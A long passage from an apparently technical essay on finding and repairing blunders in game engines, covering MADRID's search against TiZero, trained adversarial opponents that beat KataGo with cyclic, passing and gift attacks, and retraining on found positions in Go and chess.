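A goal for A counts as 1, a goal for B as −1, and no goal as 0. Each game stops at the first goal or after 128 time steps, and MADRID averages four repetitions. The maximum regret is 2, reached when R always scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero always concedes against itself. One position in the archive reached 1.75.

In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference player did better than TiZero, and in about 70% the reference player scored. These percentages don't measure how often TiZero fails overall, because the archive keeps only the worst failures. On randomly generated positions, the average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was stronger than all the reference players.

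Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a version of MADRID that kept the archive but generated every new position from scratch. It did about as well as the original at first and then fell behind, which suggests that building on earlier failures helps.

The researchers then watched the highest-scoring examples and described 11 kinds of mistake. For example, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and hesitated in front of the opponent's goal until the goalkeeper took the ball. The archive's cells record only where the ball started and which reference player did better, not the kind of mistake.

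MADRID would need two changes to find blunders by the strict definition used for Go and chess. Its reference player faces TiZero, so it can do better by exploiting TiZero's weak defence even if TiZero's own attacking play was sound. A Go or chess tester would need an examiner or tablebase to confirm that the target's move changed the result under best play. The football positions also begin with the players placed at random, so they can be far from anything in a real match.

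### A possible archive for Go and chess

Nobody appears to have published a quality-diversity search for the blunders of a Go or chess engine. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) includes MADRID as a chapter, then covers a different class of systems. Zahavy and colleagues study diversity in chess, but among players rather than among one engine's failures.

The proposed features in this table were chosen to match the weaknesses researchers have already found. They would give 120 cells for Go and 96 for chess.

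| Game | Feature | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Shape of the weakest large group | Open chain; closed loop |
| Go | Liberties of that group | 1; 2; 3; 4–5; 6 or more |
| Go | Location of that group | Corner; side; centre |
| Go | Longest ladder available, in moves | None; under 10; 10–30; over 30 |
| Chess | Difference in material, in points | 0–1; 2–4; 5–9; 10 or more |
| Chess | Pairs of pawns that block each other | 0–1; 2–3; 4–5; 6–8 |
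| Chess | Pieces on the board, including pawns and kings | Up to 7; 8–16; 17–32 |
| Chess | Moves since the last capture or pawn move | Under 25; 25 or more |

The score for each position would be how much worse the engine's move is than the best move, as judged by a tablebase or an examiner. The search should start from positions in recorded games and limit the total number of changes made to each one. Limiting only the size of each step is not enough, because fifty small changes can add up to a board that no game would reach.

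Even with sensible features, one weakness can fill several cells. The fortress against an extra bishop has a material difference of three points and three pairs of blocked pawns. The Penrose position has a difference of 29 points and three pairs, and Rudolph's position, once White has completed the wall, has 13 points and eight pairs. The three positions would go into different cells, although an engine may misjudge them all for the same reason.

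An archive could also make it cheaper to estimate how common blunders are. The tester would draw new positions at random from recorded games within each cell, measure the failure rate f, and weight it by the cell's share w of all recorded positions:

overall rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Suppose a cell contains 0.1% of recorded positions, and the engine blunders in 20 of 10,000 positions drawn from it. The cell then contributes two blunders per million recorded positions. A tester who sampled from all recorded positions would need about ten million to collect 20 such blunders. The cells where the search found nothing still need testing. If 400,000 independent positions from the rest of the archive contained no blunder, those cells could contribute up to about 7.5 blunders per million.

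### Using discovered motifs as features

A language model can also propose features. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) have a model write short programs that each return yes or no for a board. One of their Go motifs compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties, similar to the liberty feature in the table. A chess motif detects a knight with few safe squares or a bishop trapped by its own pawns.

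For chess, their method tests each motif on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. It keeps a motif only if it applies to a larger share of the winning positions, by more than one percentage point. If an existing motif also applies to more than 70% of the winning positions where a new motif applies, the method treats the two as near-duplicates and keeps only the one that better separates winning from losing positions. A similar overlap rule could help remove duplicate features from an archive.

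The motifs can't yet be used to group blunders, because they are meant to explain why one side is better. Their labels also come from engines, Stockfish for chess and KataGo for Go, so a fortress that Stockfish wrongly rates as winning could be labeled a winning position. The motifs are also unreliable on new positions. Press and Golubev score each motif by its lowest accuracy across three types of unseen position, and the best language models averaged only about 0.30 in chess and 0.31 in Go.

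A tester could adapt the method by replacing the winning and losing positions with blunders and similar positions that the engine plays correctly. A motif that applied to 60% of the blunders but only 5% of the others would suggest a possible cause, which the tester could check by changing that feature on the board. But with only a few dozen blunders, the model could easily pick out irrelevant details. When Press and Golubev asked models for motifs directly, one answer was that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. The tester should therefore withhold some of the blunders from the model until the final test, and these should come from different games.

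## What a search over positions shows and what a trained opponent shows

A trained opponent, unlike a position search, has to play from the empty board to reach a position the engine handles badly, so every failure it finds can make the engine lose a game. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such opponents against KataGo for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

### How the opponent learns

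The opponent has its own AlphaZero-style network and search, and it plays against a copy of KataGo that no longer learns. It can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to the weights. It trains only on positions where it was the one to move, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

In ordinary self-play, an engine's search uses its own network to predict the other side's moves. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent whose search instead samples KataGo's moves from the priors of KataGo's network. On the opponent's own turns, the search uses the usual MCTS rule.

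Suppose the opponent has a move that prepares to capture some of KataGo's stones. KataGo's priors give 30% to the reply that saves them and 70% to moves elsewhere. If the capture is worth 1 and a failed attempt −1, a search based on KataGo's best defence would value the preparation at −1. The modified search values it at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, so the opponent may well play it.

The simpler version of the opponent's search treats KataGo as if it never looked ahead. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search to predict each reply, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. With 600 visits for the opponent and 4,096 for KataGo, one move could take about 2.5 million evaluations. The team mostly used the simpler version.

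The opponent's network starts with random weights, is much smaller than KataGo's, and needs about 1/48 of the computation per evaluation. At first it would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn very little, so Wang and colleagues trained it against a sequence of increasingly strong versions. It began against an early version of KataGo without search and moved to the next version whenever it won more than half its games. The eleventh version in the sequence was the strongest one with a reliable rating at the time. KataGo's visits then rose in steps from 2 to 131,072, and the opponent had to win 75% of its games at each step.

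Training the opponent took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip. That is just under 14% of 15,881 days, the team's minimum estimate for training KataGo. The opponent played only about a million games, against KataGo's 57 million, but the later ones took a lot of compute because KataGo was searching deeply. After using 7.6% as much compute as KataGo's training, the opponent already won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

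### Results against KataGo and other engines

The table shows how often the finished opponent, using 600 visits of its own, beat KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its 95% interval is about 58% to 84%. KataGo also ran that search on 1,024 threads, which tends to weaken a search of a given size. Even so, a search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so deeper search is not a practical defence.

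*Cyclic attack*, a page on the project's website, lists eight of the games at ten million visits. The opponent won six of them, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points. It gives up most of the board while it prepares the capture, so it loses heavily if the capture fails.

The opponent is otherwise a poor player. Over a month on the Go server KGS, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level. A novice on the research team also beat it. This rules out the explanation that the team had trained a stronger engine. The general approach also works on other targets. Timbers and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits.

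Wang and colleagues then tested their opponent on engines it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, although its search was still predicting KataGo's replies. Those win rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either engine at the settings used.

After studying the opponent's games, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won after giving the bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. So the weakness doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves, and a person can learn to exploit it.

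### The dispute over passing

The first version of the paper, from 2022, described a different opponent. *Pass attack*, another page on the website, explains how that opponent won. It secured one corner and scattered weak stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo could easily have captured these stones, but without search it usually passed instead. The opponent then passed too, ending the game. Under the automatic scoring rule, the opponent received points for its corner, while KataGo received nothing for the empty points it had not secured.

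In 250 games against a trained opponent, KataGo's network passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was about to lose by 86. Training the opponent took 0.13% of KataGo's compute.

Lan and colleagues objected that players normally apply this scoring rule only after capturing the dead stones, and that KataGo would have won under a realistic judgement. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained on this rule, received it as an input, and had its optional settings for human-style passing switched off. KataGo's author, David Wu, estimated that the exact rule set made up a few percent of the training data, or 10% to 20% with close variants included.

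KataGo lost under the rules it was set to play, but the loss is little evidence of how well it reads a fight.

The passing opponent was also fragile. It won 87.8% of games against KataGo at 8 visits, but only when it ran KataGo's real search to predict the replies, and it could no longer win once KataGo used 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it still had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The passing opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version. A new opponent, trained against the restricted engine, learned to capture cyclic groups. The table shows this opponent's results against KataGo without the restriction. Because it takes the stones off the board, its wins don't depend on the scoring of dead stones. Lan and colleagues' objection therefore applies to the passing opponent but not to the cyclic one.

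The restriction also created a new weakness. In a seki, a local standoff where whichever side plays first loses its stones, the right choice may be to pass. The restricted KataGo couldn't pass, and another opponent learned to set up these standoffs. That opponent lost to the ordinary KataGo, so the flaw it had found came from the restriction. Anyone who modifies an engine for a test should repeat the winning games against the original.

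Wang and colleagues criticise the added-stone search because anyone who could force KataGo to waste a move could win more easily, for example by making it resign. This is a good reason not to treat the added stones as a way to beat KataGo, but it doesn't show that KataGo evaluates the resulting boards correctly.

### Weighing a blunder by how often it is reached

A simple model helps to explain why the two methods find different things. Let ρ(s) be the probability that position s occurs when the opponent plays the engine. Let L(s) be the cost of the engine's move there, which is 2 if the move turns a win into a loss. The position adds

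ρ(s) × L(s)

to the opponent's gain. The sum over all positions where the engine moves, minus whatever the opponent gives away through its own mistakes, is how much better the opponent does than it would if both sides played perfectly. The largest gain that any opponent could achieve is called the engine's exploitability. Computing it exactly is infeasible for Go, but each trained opponent gives a lower bound.

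Suppose the engine turns a win into a loss in both position A and position B, and the opponent reaches A in 90% of games and B in one game in a billion. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, exploiting A adds 1.8 to the opponent's average score and exploiting B adds 0.000000002. In a million training games, the opponent would have about a 0.1% chance of meeting B. Once it can exploit A, it wins at least 90% of its games, and winning all the others would add at most 0.2. Training therefore finds A, and the opponent would gain little from further search.

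A position search can return both A and B. It measures a loss of 2 in each and has no information about ρ, so it can't tell them apart.

The passing weakness behaved like position A. It was so easy to reach that a hand-written program playing random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo playing without search. The trained opponent learned to exploit the cyclic weakness only after the restriction had removed the easier passing weakness.

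If the probability of reaching B is one in a billion, whether an opponent can learn to raise it depends on which side has to make the unusual moves. Suppose B requires nine unusual moves by the opponent, each of which it currently plays 10% of the time, and only natural replies by the engine. The probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, but the opponent could learn to play those moves every time. If B instead requires three strange moves by the engine, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the overall probability is the same, but no opponent can raise it along that route. Lan and colleagues' positions are closer to the second case, because the engine's side must have wasted a turn.

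### Cost, variety and locating the mistake

Position search takes much less computation when the target plays without search. Lan and colleagues used about 800,000 network evaluations per recorded game, at the stricter threshold, to look for a losing move by KataGo's network. KataGo uses nearly that many for its own moves in one 370-move game at 4,096 visits. Training the cyclic opponent took about a million games, though many of them were at lower settings.

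The comparison changes when KataGo searches deeply. If the position search had to try as many boards at 4,096 visits as it did at 50, KataGo's evaluations for one recorded game would take as much computation as about 480 complete games. An opponent that has finished training beats KataGo in nearly every game at 4,096 visits, so each new failure then takes little more computation than a single game.

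A trained opponent also needs no examiner, because the rules determine who won. The tester still has to check that the opponent isn't simply a better player and, as the passing dispute showed, that the scoring rule is one people care about. But the result of a game doesn't identify the mistake. KataGo makes about 185 moves in a 370-move game, and its own evaluation often falls too late to show which move lost the game. A position search reports the position and the wrong move, if its examiner is right.

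Comparing how many distinct weaknesses the methods find is harder. A trained opponent tends to specialise. As the passing opponent improved against KataGo's strongest network, its win rate against an older network fell to about 22%. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that most of the reliable attacks that later opponents found were variants of the cyclic attack. An exception came from restarting training from an early copy of the opponent that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The retrained opponent learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, in a situation where the rule against repeating a position stopped KataGo from recapturing.

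The added-stone search succeeded on many different boards, but Lan and colleagues didn't group the failures by cause, so their results can't show whether the search found more kinds of weakness than the trained opponents did or only more examples.

The trained opponent remains effective at much higher visit counts. Adding one stone produced a losing move in only 21% of games at 50 visits, while the cyclic opponent won most of its games at ten million. For most of its training, the cyclic opponent also struggled against KataGo with search, and it improved when it began to set traps that take longer to spring. A program that can only add useless stones to an existing game has no comparable way to build a deeper trap.

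### Whether unreachable blunders matter

A blunder in a position the engine never enters is harmless if the engine only needs to win games from the empty board. In the model, such a position has ρ = 0 against every opponent, so it adds nothing to the engine's exploitability.

Showing that a position is unreachable is much harder. Before the cyclic opponent, nobody was known to have exploited loops consistently, and a count of loops in KataGo's self-play games would have suggested that they hardly mattered. Failed training runs are also weak evidence that a position is unreachable. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes several versions of KataGo that seemed to resist the opponents trained against them, until a later opponent beat them all.

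People also use engines to analyse positions that the engines didn't create. When someone reviews a game between two beginners, it doesn't matter that KataGo would never have played the earlier moves. The relevant ρ is then the probability that a user enters the position, and two wasted moves in a row are quite plausible in a beginner's game. Lan and colleagues argue more broadly that a human can start playing from any legal position, so a Go engine that generalises well should find a decent move there too.

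This reply applies to only some of their examples, because a blunder that depends on the move history may disappear under KataGo's default analysis settings. If the engine also never reaches the position in play, the blunder matters to hardly anyone. A blunder that remains when the history is hidden can still mislead a user.

Unreachable positions are also worth studying because they can expose something the network has failed to learn. The hand-built board of separate black groups looks nothing like a real game, but it inspired Wang and colleagues to start their project. Their paired boards with open and closed loops also helped isolate the cause of the cyclic weakness. For this purpose, the tester needs to show that the same error appears on other boards, because an error on a single strange position may not generalize.

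### Combining the two methods

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to take the decisive position from a game the trained opponent won and test the engine on it, as Wang and colleagues did with their cyclic positions. The opponent won less often when KataGo searched more, but that couldn't show whether the extra search improved KataGo's judgement. The opponent also predicts KataGo less accurately when KataGo searches deeply, and KataGo might form fewer loops. Testing on fixed positions rules out both explanations, and KataGo still did better on them with more visits.

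The team used the same approach on the opponent's own mistakes. The opponent lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and Pelrine found that it had been winning in five of the nine. The team gave it a position from each of these five games again, this time using a real search to predict KataGo's replies. The opponent found the right move in two of the positions with 10 visits per predicted reply and in all five with 100,000. Some of KataGo's wins at high visit counts therefore came from the opponent's poor model of KataGo, not from KataGo's search detecting the danger.

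Finding the decisive positions took an expert, but an examiner could do part of the work. It could work backwards from the capture, trying moves that might save the group, until it reached a position the engine could still have won. Knowing how the game ended would give it a useful hint, much like the one Lan and colleagues give their examiner. A position search could then make small changes to that position to see how far the weakness extends.

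The reverse combination uses position search to give the opponent a head start. Lan and colleagues suggest training an opponent with the blind spots that their program finds. One way to do it would be as follows:

1. Start games at the position where the engine blunders, and train the opponent until it wins from there reliably.
2. Move the starting point a few moves earlier and train again.
3. Repeat until the games start from the empty board, or until the engine stops entering the position.

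If the position was rare only because the opponent seldom tried the right moves, this training should make it much more common. If training stalls because the engine keeps avoiding the position, the tester learns roughly where along the route that happens. Either way, the tester would get an estimate of ρ, which the position search couldn't provide. The final win rate has to come from games that start on the empty board, because starting next to a blunder would inflate it for any opponent.

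Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, tested a related idea, although they trained the engine itself and not an opponent against a frozen target. Their method restarts self-play from positions that the engine misjudged. For a game with final result z, the regret of the position at move t is

R(s_t) = (1 / (T − t)) × Σ (V(s_i) − z)²

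where the sum runs from move t to the last move T, and V(s_i) is the search's value for the move chosen at move i. An additional part of the network learns to rank positions by regret, which lets the method also pick promising positions that the search considered but the game never reached. A buffer stores the positions with the highest regret, and later games start from them more often.

On average over 9×9 Go and two other board games, this made the engine 77 Elo stronger than ordinary AlphaZero training did, and 89 Elo stronger than Go-Exploit, an earlier method that restarts from stored positions without favouring the misjudged ones. When Tsai and colleagues continued training a 9×9 Go engine that had nearly stopped improving, its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%, while the other two methods brought no improvement. This is good evidence that restarting from misjudged positions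 makes training more efficient, but only indirect evidence about finding blunders, because the experiment measured general playing strength.

Regret from self-play would also miss some of the errors that a trained opponent finds. Suppose the engine values its position at 0.9 because it wrongly evaluates a group as safe. If the other side captures the group and wins, each such position adds (0.9 − (−1))² = 3.61 to the sum, but if the other side makes the same mistake and never attacks, the engine wins and each position adds only (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Starting from positions that an examiner has already confirmed as blunders would avoid this problem, because the opponent would begin with a capture available and could learn to carry it out.

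## Training on the positions found and testing the repair

Once a search has found positions that an engine gets wrong, the engine's developers can start self-play games from them. KataGo's developer did this with cyclic groups, and Zahavy and colleagues did it with chess fortresses. Both engines became much better at the positions they practised. But new opponents kept beating KataGo by capturing cyclic groups of other shapes, and the chess engine did badly on a family of fortresses it had not practised.

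### How a position enters training

The developer supplies a board, the side to move, and any history or counters that the engine's input requires. The engine then plays both sides to the end of the game, and the developer trains it on that game as on any other. The developer does not specify which side should win or which move is right.

Starting self-play games from the positions found can correct an error that ordinary self-play would confirm, such as rating a group as safe because nobody captures it. Suppose the capture takes twenty accurate moves, and the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one. The capture succeeds about once in a million attempts. In games that start when only three of those moves remain, it succeeds once in eight, and the results contradict the network's evaluation. Once the network evaluates these late positions correctly, the search can detect the danger from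 a few moves further back, and later games correct the network's evaluations of earlier positions too.

The starting point therefore matters. If games start too early, both sides may share the mistake, and the results will reinforce it. If they start too late, the engine may learn to complete a capture without learning how to prevent one.

### KataGo's training on cyclic groups

KataGo's main training run began using cyclic positions in December 2022. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, in which Tom Tseng and colleagues tested the resulting networks, reports that 0.08% of self-play games initially started from these positions. The positions were written by hand, based on the original cyclic opponent's strategy. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other configurations. At the current pace of about 57,000 training games a day, according to KataGo's project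 page, 0.08% would be about 46 games a day.

After two months, Wu reported that KataGo's priors and evaluations had shifted dramatically in many of these positions. They were still improving with each new network, though some tactical situations seemed harder to learn. Wu had estimated that large loops in danger of capture arise in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, and the rapid change supported his view that they had been too rare for the network to learn a general method.

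The retrained networks beat the original opponent, but *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research project's website, explains that the opponent could be retrained too. The table shows how the strongest opponents did against successive KataGo networks.

| KataGo network | Practice on cyclic positions | Opponent | KataGo's visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| June 2022 | None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
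| May 2023 | 5 months | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | Retrained with larger loops | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | Retrained with larger loops | 65,536 | 56% |

The win rates at 4,096 visits show that each network still had a weakness that an opponent could learn to exploit with further training. The rise in those rates doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat, because the opponents trained in different ways and for different lengths of time. The researchers stopped training the last opponent while it was still improving, so 75% may understate how often an opponent could win.

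The May 2024 KataGo network shows why passing the old tests is weak evidence of a repair. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attacks that had beaten the December network to the training data. The cyclic opponent's win rate at 4,096 visits then fell from 65% to 3%. Another opponent, which used an unrelated "gift" attack, had won 91% of its games at 512 visits but lost all 200 against the May network. Those two results alone would suggest that KataGo was almost fully repaired.

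Tseng and colleagues then trained the opponent that won 75%. Its training took 293 days of computation on one V100 chip, about 0.7% of the computation used to train KataGo's network, although it started from an earlier opponent that had already taken 3,378 days. The new opponent also won 35% of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the opponent trained specifically to beat that network. KataGo was therefore already weak to larger loops before the February update, but the earlier opponent had not found this weakness.

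Losing all 200 games puts an upper limit of about 1.5% on that opponent's win rate, but it doesn't limit how often another opponent could win. The old opponents are also an unusually easy test for the new network, because KataGo had practised positions from their games.

### The gift attack

The gift attack makes KataGo give away two stones for nothing. It works as follows:

1. KataGo has a single stone next to an empty point. It plays on that point, and the opponent can now capture both stones.
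2. The opponent captures them with one stone of its own.
3. KataGo wants to capture this stone by playing where its first stone stood. But this would recreate the board from before step 1, and the positional superko rule forbids any earlier board from recurring.

Some versions of the rule forbid repeating a board position only if the same side is to move. KataGo could recapture under those, because the other side would be to move. Even under the positional rule, a threat elsewhere can help, because the opponent's answer changes the board and makes the recapture legal.

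*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, follows one game against the December network. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones on move 206, when this did no serious harm. The opponent later made one eye in a group that should have been dead, so another gift would let it make a second. KataGo offered that gift on move 344, then made the same mistake on the other side of the board on move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

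An amateur could avoid this by not offering the stones. KataGo's network receives a map of the moves that superko forbids on the current board, and the gift would gain nothing if the recapture were legal. After learning about the attack, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions it produced, so the training on cyclic groups probably did not create the weakness.

More search helps against the gift attack. The Go expert Kellin Pelrine reproduced it when KataGo played with one visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. By contrast, he beat the December network at 4,096 visits with a large cyclic group after only two failed attempts. The smaller loop that the earlier opponent favoured was harder to copy, and he needed more than 20 failed attempts before he won with it at 512 visits.

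### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer added new positions after each published attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up by alternating between training an opponent and training KataGo to resist it. They ran nine rounds, starting from the June 2022 network. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest opponent and the rest against itself. Playing the opponent directly takes more games than starting from chosen positions, but nobody has to select the positions.

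Each defence soon beat the latest opponent, usually in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. In the discussion where Wu described KataGo's early progress, a commenter had predicted that the engine might repeatedly learn to guard against loops in one corner and then forget this while learning about another. In this experiment, the defended networks kept beating all the earlier opponents, probably because games from every previous round stayed in the training data.

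The final network was still vulnerable to new attacks. The last opponent won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine opponents used cyclic groups, but the loops varied in size, location and the stones inside them. People barely notice these differences because the same defence, capturing the inner group, works each time, but the network didn't generalise reliably from one variant to the next.

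Another opponent, trained from an early copy that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, also learned to use a loop. It won 81% of games against the final network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other new opponent won 59% at 4,096 visits, so the defence would have wrongly seemed to hold there if only this one had been tested. An attack can therefore fail because of a poor training run rather than a strong defence.

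Training the opponents took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, so faster ways to find varied attacks might help more than longer training against each one. A position search could supply some of these attacks, but it would have to find new kinds of loop, not just small variations on those KataGo had already trained against.

### Transformer networks

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether a different kind of network would avoid the weakness. They trained a vision transformer through self-play, without any cyclic starting positions. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals.

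The original cyclic opponent won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without training against it. An opponent retrained against it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Including its earlier training, this opponent had used nearly five times as much computation as the transformer. The result shows that the transformer had the weakness, but not that an opponent trained from scratch could exploit it with little computation. The researchers leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. They also mention another team's hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers, which resisted cyclic positions better than a purely convolutional network but still failed on some.

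The results may not apply to the transformers that entered KataGo's main run in August 2026, which have had much more training. There is no mention of cyclic positions in KataGo's update log, which has entries up to 15 September 2026, so it's unclear whether these networks are still trained on them. The developers think training problems are making the transformers weaker than they should be, and they are experimenting with fixes. The run's Elo ratings are based only on games between KataGo networks, so we can't tell from a higher rating whether the cyclic weakness has changed.

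### Chess puzzles as starting positions

Zahavy and colleagues started half of their chess engine's self-play games from the normal opening position and the other half from a random position in the Penrose and Challenge sets. The sets contain 68 listed positions, so each was the starting position for about 0.7% of all games, about nine times the share that KataGo at first gave to all its cyclic positions combined.

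The reduced-scale AlphaZero's score on the Penrose set rose from 3.64% to 96.23%, and its score on the Challenge set from 11.76% to 76.47%. The fully trained AlphaZero solved more than 40% of the Penrose set without this practice, so longer ordinary training might also have produced some of the improvement. Because the reduced-scale engine was tested on the same positions it had practised, these scores don't show whether it had learned anything general about fortresses.

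Two further experiments, both on the Penrose set, tested that.

| Positions used in training | Positions used in the test | Solved |
|---|---|---:|
| All 53 | The same 53 | 96.23% |
| A random 36 | The other 17 | 88.24% (15) |
| 36 from other families | Penrose's original position and its variants, 17 in all | 11.76% (2) |

In the random split, versions of the same position could appear in both training and test. For example, the engine might train on a fortress with two bishops and then be tested on the same fortress with three. When the researchers kept Penrose's original position and all its variants out of training, the engine solved only two of them, even though it had trained on variants of Penrose's second position and two dozen other fortresses and blocked positions. The 95% intervals for the share solved are wide, about 64% to 99% for the random split and 1% to 36% for the held-out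 Penrose positions, but they don't overlap.

The random split may also overstate what the engine learned, because calling every position in the set a draw would score about 87%, almost the same as the engine's 88.24%. The separate-family test shows that the engine had not simply adopted this rule. Only seven positions in the whole set aren't draws, so the rule would have solved at least 10 of the 17 positions in that test, or 59%. The engine might still have learned to predict draws in positions that closely resemble the ones it practised. Including similar-looking wins in the test set would show whether it had.

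The researchers then added three changes, one on top of another:

- **Intermediate positions.** An engine that never finds the first move of a Challenge solution gets little practice at the rest. Starting some games partway through the solutions raised the Challenge score from 76.47% to 88.23%.
- **More exploration.** The engine chose each of its first 15 moves at random, favouring moves with more visits, before returning to its normal choice. The Challenge score rose to 94.11%.
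- **The half-move clock.** This is the counter for the fifty-move rule, which ends the game at 100. The researchers started some games with the counter at 20, 40, 60 or 80 as well as 0. From 80, a fortress needs to hold for only 20 more half-moves, so the engine sees the draw much sooner. The Penrose score rose from 96.23% to 100%.

Each improvement is only one or two puzzles, so the gains are weak evidence of which change matters most. But each change addresses a plausible obstacle to learning from self-play, and a developer could use all three with other positions.

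### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues also tried training several chess players with different styles, without letting them practise the puzzles. One network represented ten players and received an extra input that identified which one was playing. The first player trained only on game results. Each of the others received a mixture of two rewards:

r = (1 − λ)·r_d + λ·r_e

Here r_e is the reward for the game's result, r_d is a reward for being different, and λ sets the balance between them. To calculate r_d, training compares where a player usually puts its pieces with the habits of its most similar teammate. If d is the distance between them and ℓ₀ is the target distance, r_d is proportional to

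1 − (d/ℓ₀)³

At half the target distance this factor is 0.875, which pushes the two players apart. At the target distance it is zero, and beyond that it becomes negative and pulls them back together. This keeps the players from becoming so unusual that they play badly.

The researchers scored the team in two ways. The oracle score counts a puzzle as solved if any of the ten players solves it, which requires knowing the answer. The other method uses a selection rule that must choose a player from the search results alone. The main rule, Gap, considers the players whose evaluations are close to the highest and picks the one with the lowest evaluation among them, to guard against overconfidence. The table shows the results with 100 million visits per player.

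| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | First player | Team, Gap rule | Team, oracle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Penrose | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Challenge | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
| Hard puzzles from computer chess enthusiasts | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |

The rule for choosing among the players did no better than always using the first one on the Penrose and Challenge sets, but on the third set it recovered more than half of the oracle's advantage over the first player. Running ten players takes ten searches, so part of a team's gain could come from the extra computation. However, different players together solved more Lichess puzzles than the first player did when it repeated its search the same number of times.

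In matches against AlphaZero, the first player was 30 Elo stronger. Selecting among the players raised the advantage to 50 Elo, and the oracle reached 60. Matches used a different selection method, which chose the player with the best results in other games from the same opening against the same opponent. An engine facing a new opponent would not have those results.

A team like this does not repair a particular error in the network, but it could help a tester find errors. If the players disagree about who is winning, at least one has misjudged the position, so the position is worth sending to an examiner.

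### How to test a repair

These experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Group the failures by cause and keep whole groups out of training. Include similar-looking positions with the opposite result in the tests.
2. Train two copies of the engine for the same number of games, only one of which practises the chosen positions. KataGo's networks received a lot of ordinary training between 2022 and 2024, and their architecture changed too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the cyclic positions.
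3. Test both copies on the practised positions, on new variants and on the groups kept out of training. Record the chosen moves as well as the evaluations, and use several visit counts.
4. Search again against the repaired copy, with at least as much computation as the original search. If the search uses trained opponents, start one run from the old attack and another from a copy that has never learned it.
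5. Play an ordinary match between the two copies.

The last step is to check whether the repair has made the engine worse at normal play. After the nine rounds of attack and defence, the June 2022 network beat the final defended one in 66% of games with both networks using 4,096 visits, which corresponds to a loss of about 115 Elo. The games against trained opponents may not be the only cause, because Tseng and colleagues had also switched off several of KataGo's usual self-play features to simplify the experiment. Smaller losses need large matches to detect. A drop of 20 Elo reduces the expected score from 50% to about 47%, and the 95% margin of error is as large as that difference until around 1,200 games have been played, assuming no draws.

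The match should also cover every board size and rule set that people use the engine for. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists a 2023 network that trained for months only on 9×9 positions, including many that the main networks had badly misjudged. It became much stronger than the main networks on that board size, according to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*. But the developers warn that it will no longer evaluate other sizes accurately, which a match on 9×9 boards alone would not reveal.
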